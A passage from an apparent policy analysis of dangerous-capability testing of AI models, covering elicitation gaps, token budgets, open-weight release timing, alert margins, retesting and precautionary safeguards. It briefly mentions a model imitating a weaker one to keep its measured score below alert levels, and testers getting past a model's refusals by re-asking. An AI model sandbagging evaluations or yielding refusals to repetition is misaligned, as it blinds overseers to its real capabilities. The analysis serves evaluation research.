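| 8–10 | Ordinary tests first show the ability in a closed model |
| 12–17 | Ordinary tests first show it in an open-weight model |

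The weights would have been public for one to six months before anyone saw the ability in any model. A developer of open-weight models that tested its models with the same small budget would keep releasing dangerous models for 8 to 10 months after the first. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for people who defend computer systems, but they can use all of it only if they know about the ability when it first appears.

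The comparison assumes that open-weight models benefit from larger budgets as much as GPT-5.3 Codex did. AISI's results partly support this, because each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' abilities, so they may have been slightly closer to the frontier than it found. But AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models take longer to catch up this time, a late result on a closed model would matter less.

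Price is unlikely to deter misuse. One run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. It also sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### Safety margins

A developer can compensate for a known delay by acting at a lower score. If it sets an alert at 1/m of the real threshold, the measured score reaches the alert D × log₂(m) months before it reaches the threshold. To cancel the elicitation gap as well as a wait of *w* months for the next test and *a* months for a response, the margin has to be

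m = g × 2^((w + a)/D)

With the Lyptus figures, a wait of up to three months and a one-month response, *m* is about 5.5. A threshold of 10.5 hours would then need an alert at just under two hours, a much larger margin than a few points on a benchmark. The developer would have to know *g* to choose this margin. It could estimate *g* by running a sample of tasks with a much larger budget, as Lyptus did, and would have to repeat this for new models if the gap is growing.

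With a margin this wide, the alert would sound 14 months before models reached the threshold if the ordinary test were accurate (a *g* of 1). The developer would spend those months paying for precautions it did not yet need. A margin also does not help with a model that imitates a fixed weaker one, because the imitating model's measured score may stay below any alert level.

### Retesting

Testing more often shortens the wait for a result, but repeating the same test with the same budget doesn't narrow the elicitation gap. Testing every month instead of every six months would save two and a half months on average. In the worked example, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens would save eight to ten months. A developer with limited resources would therefore do better to run a thorough test twice a year than a low-budget one every month, if it had reason to think the gap was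 large. It could use low-budget tests to decide when to run the thorough one early.

Developers set most of the current rules themselves, and these mainly tie tests to stages in a model's life. OpenAI requires a review before internal use, which addresses the danger from such use better than Google DeepMind's full assessment before a first outside release. Neither schedule would detect improvements in elicitation after release, when somebody publishes a better scaffold or users can afford larger budgets. Detecting those would require developers to retest old models, and a developer of open-weight models could do little with the result beyond warning people.

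### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

The third response is to add protections before a dangerous capability is proven. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger safeguards against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could not rule out the need as it had for earlier models. OpenAI used the same standard when it tightened security around Astra.

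OpenAI had also been cautious with GPT-5.3 Codex, the model in the worked example, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes this as a conservative posture that early warning signs may trigger. In Irregular's tests, the model did well on individual hacking tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. A developer that had insisted on seeing a complete attack would have applied lighter safeguards. Lyptus then found that the same model could handle much longer tasks with a larger budget, so in this case the precaution was in place before the better measurement.

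Whether acting early is worthwhile depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose precautions cost C, and would prevent harm worth L if the model really has the capability. If *p* is the chance that it does, the precautions are worth their cost when

p × L > C

If the harm is 50 times as large as the cost of acting, the developer should act once the chance exceeds 2%. A "cannot rule out" standard therefore makes sense for catastrophic harm even when the capability is unlikely, but developers still need to estimate the probability, because nobody can rule out a capability completely.

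Unnecessary precautions do harm beyond wasting computing on monitoring. Safeguards against hacking can block people who are trying to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and AISI points out that advanced models help defenders as well as attackers. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, nobody can run the model on private data without going through the developer, and safety researchers lose access that some of their work requires. These losses grow with time, and a false alarm can continue indefinitely, because the tests that failed to rule out the capability usually cannot show later that the precautions were unnecessary.

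The case for caution is stronger before an open-weight release than for a closed model, whose developer can add safeguards later. If a company delays publishing weights by two months to run tests with larger budgets, it loses two months of use if the model turns out to be harmless. If it publishes first and the tests then reveal a dangerous ability, it can't correct the mistake.

Repeated use can also weaken the standard. As models reach the top of the available tests, developers will be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in almost any new frontier model, so that finding will no longer help them decide which models need the most protection. They would then have to apply strong precautions to all new frontier models by default and use evidence about capabilities mainly to decide when a model needs more.
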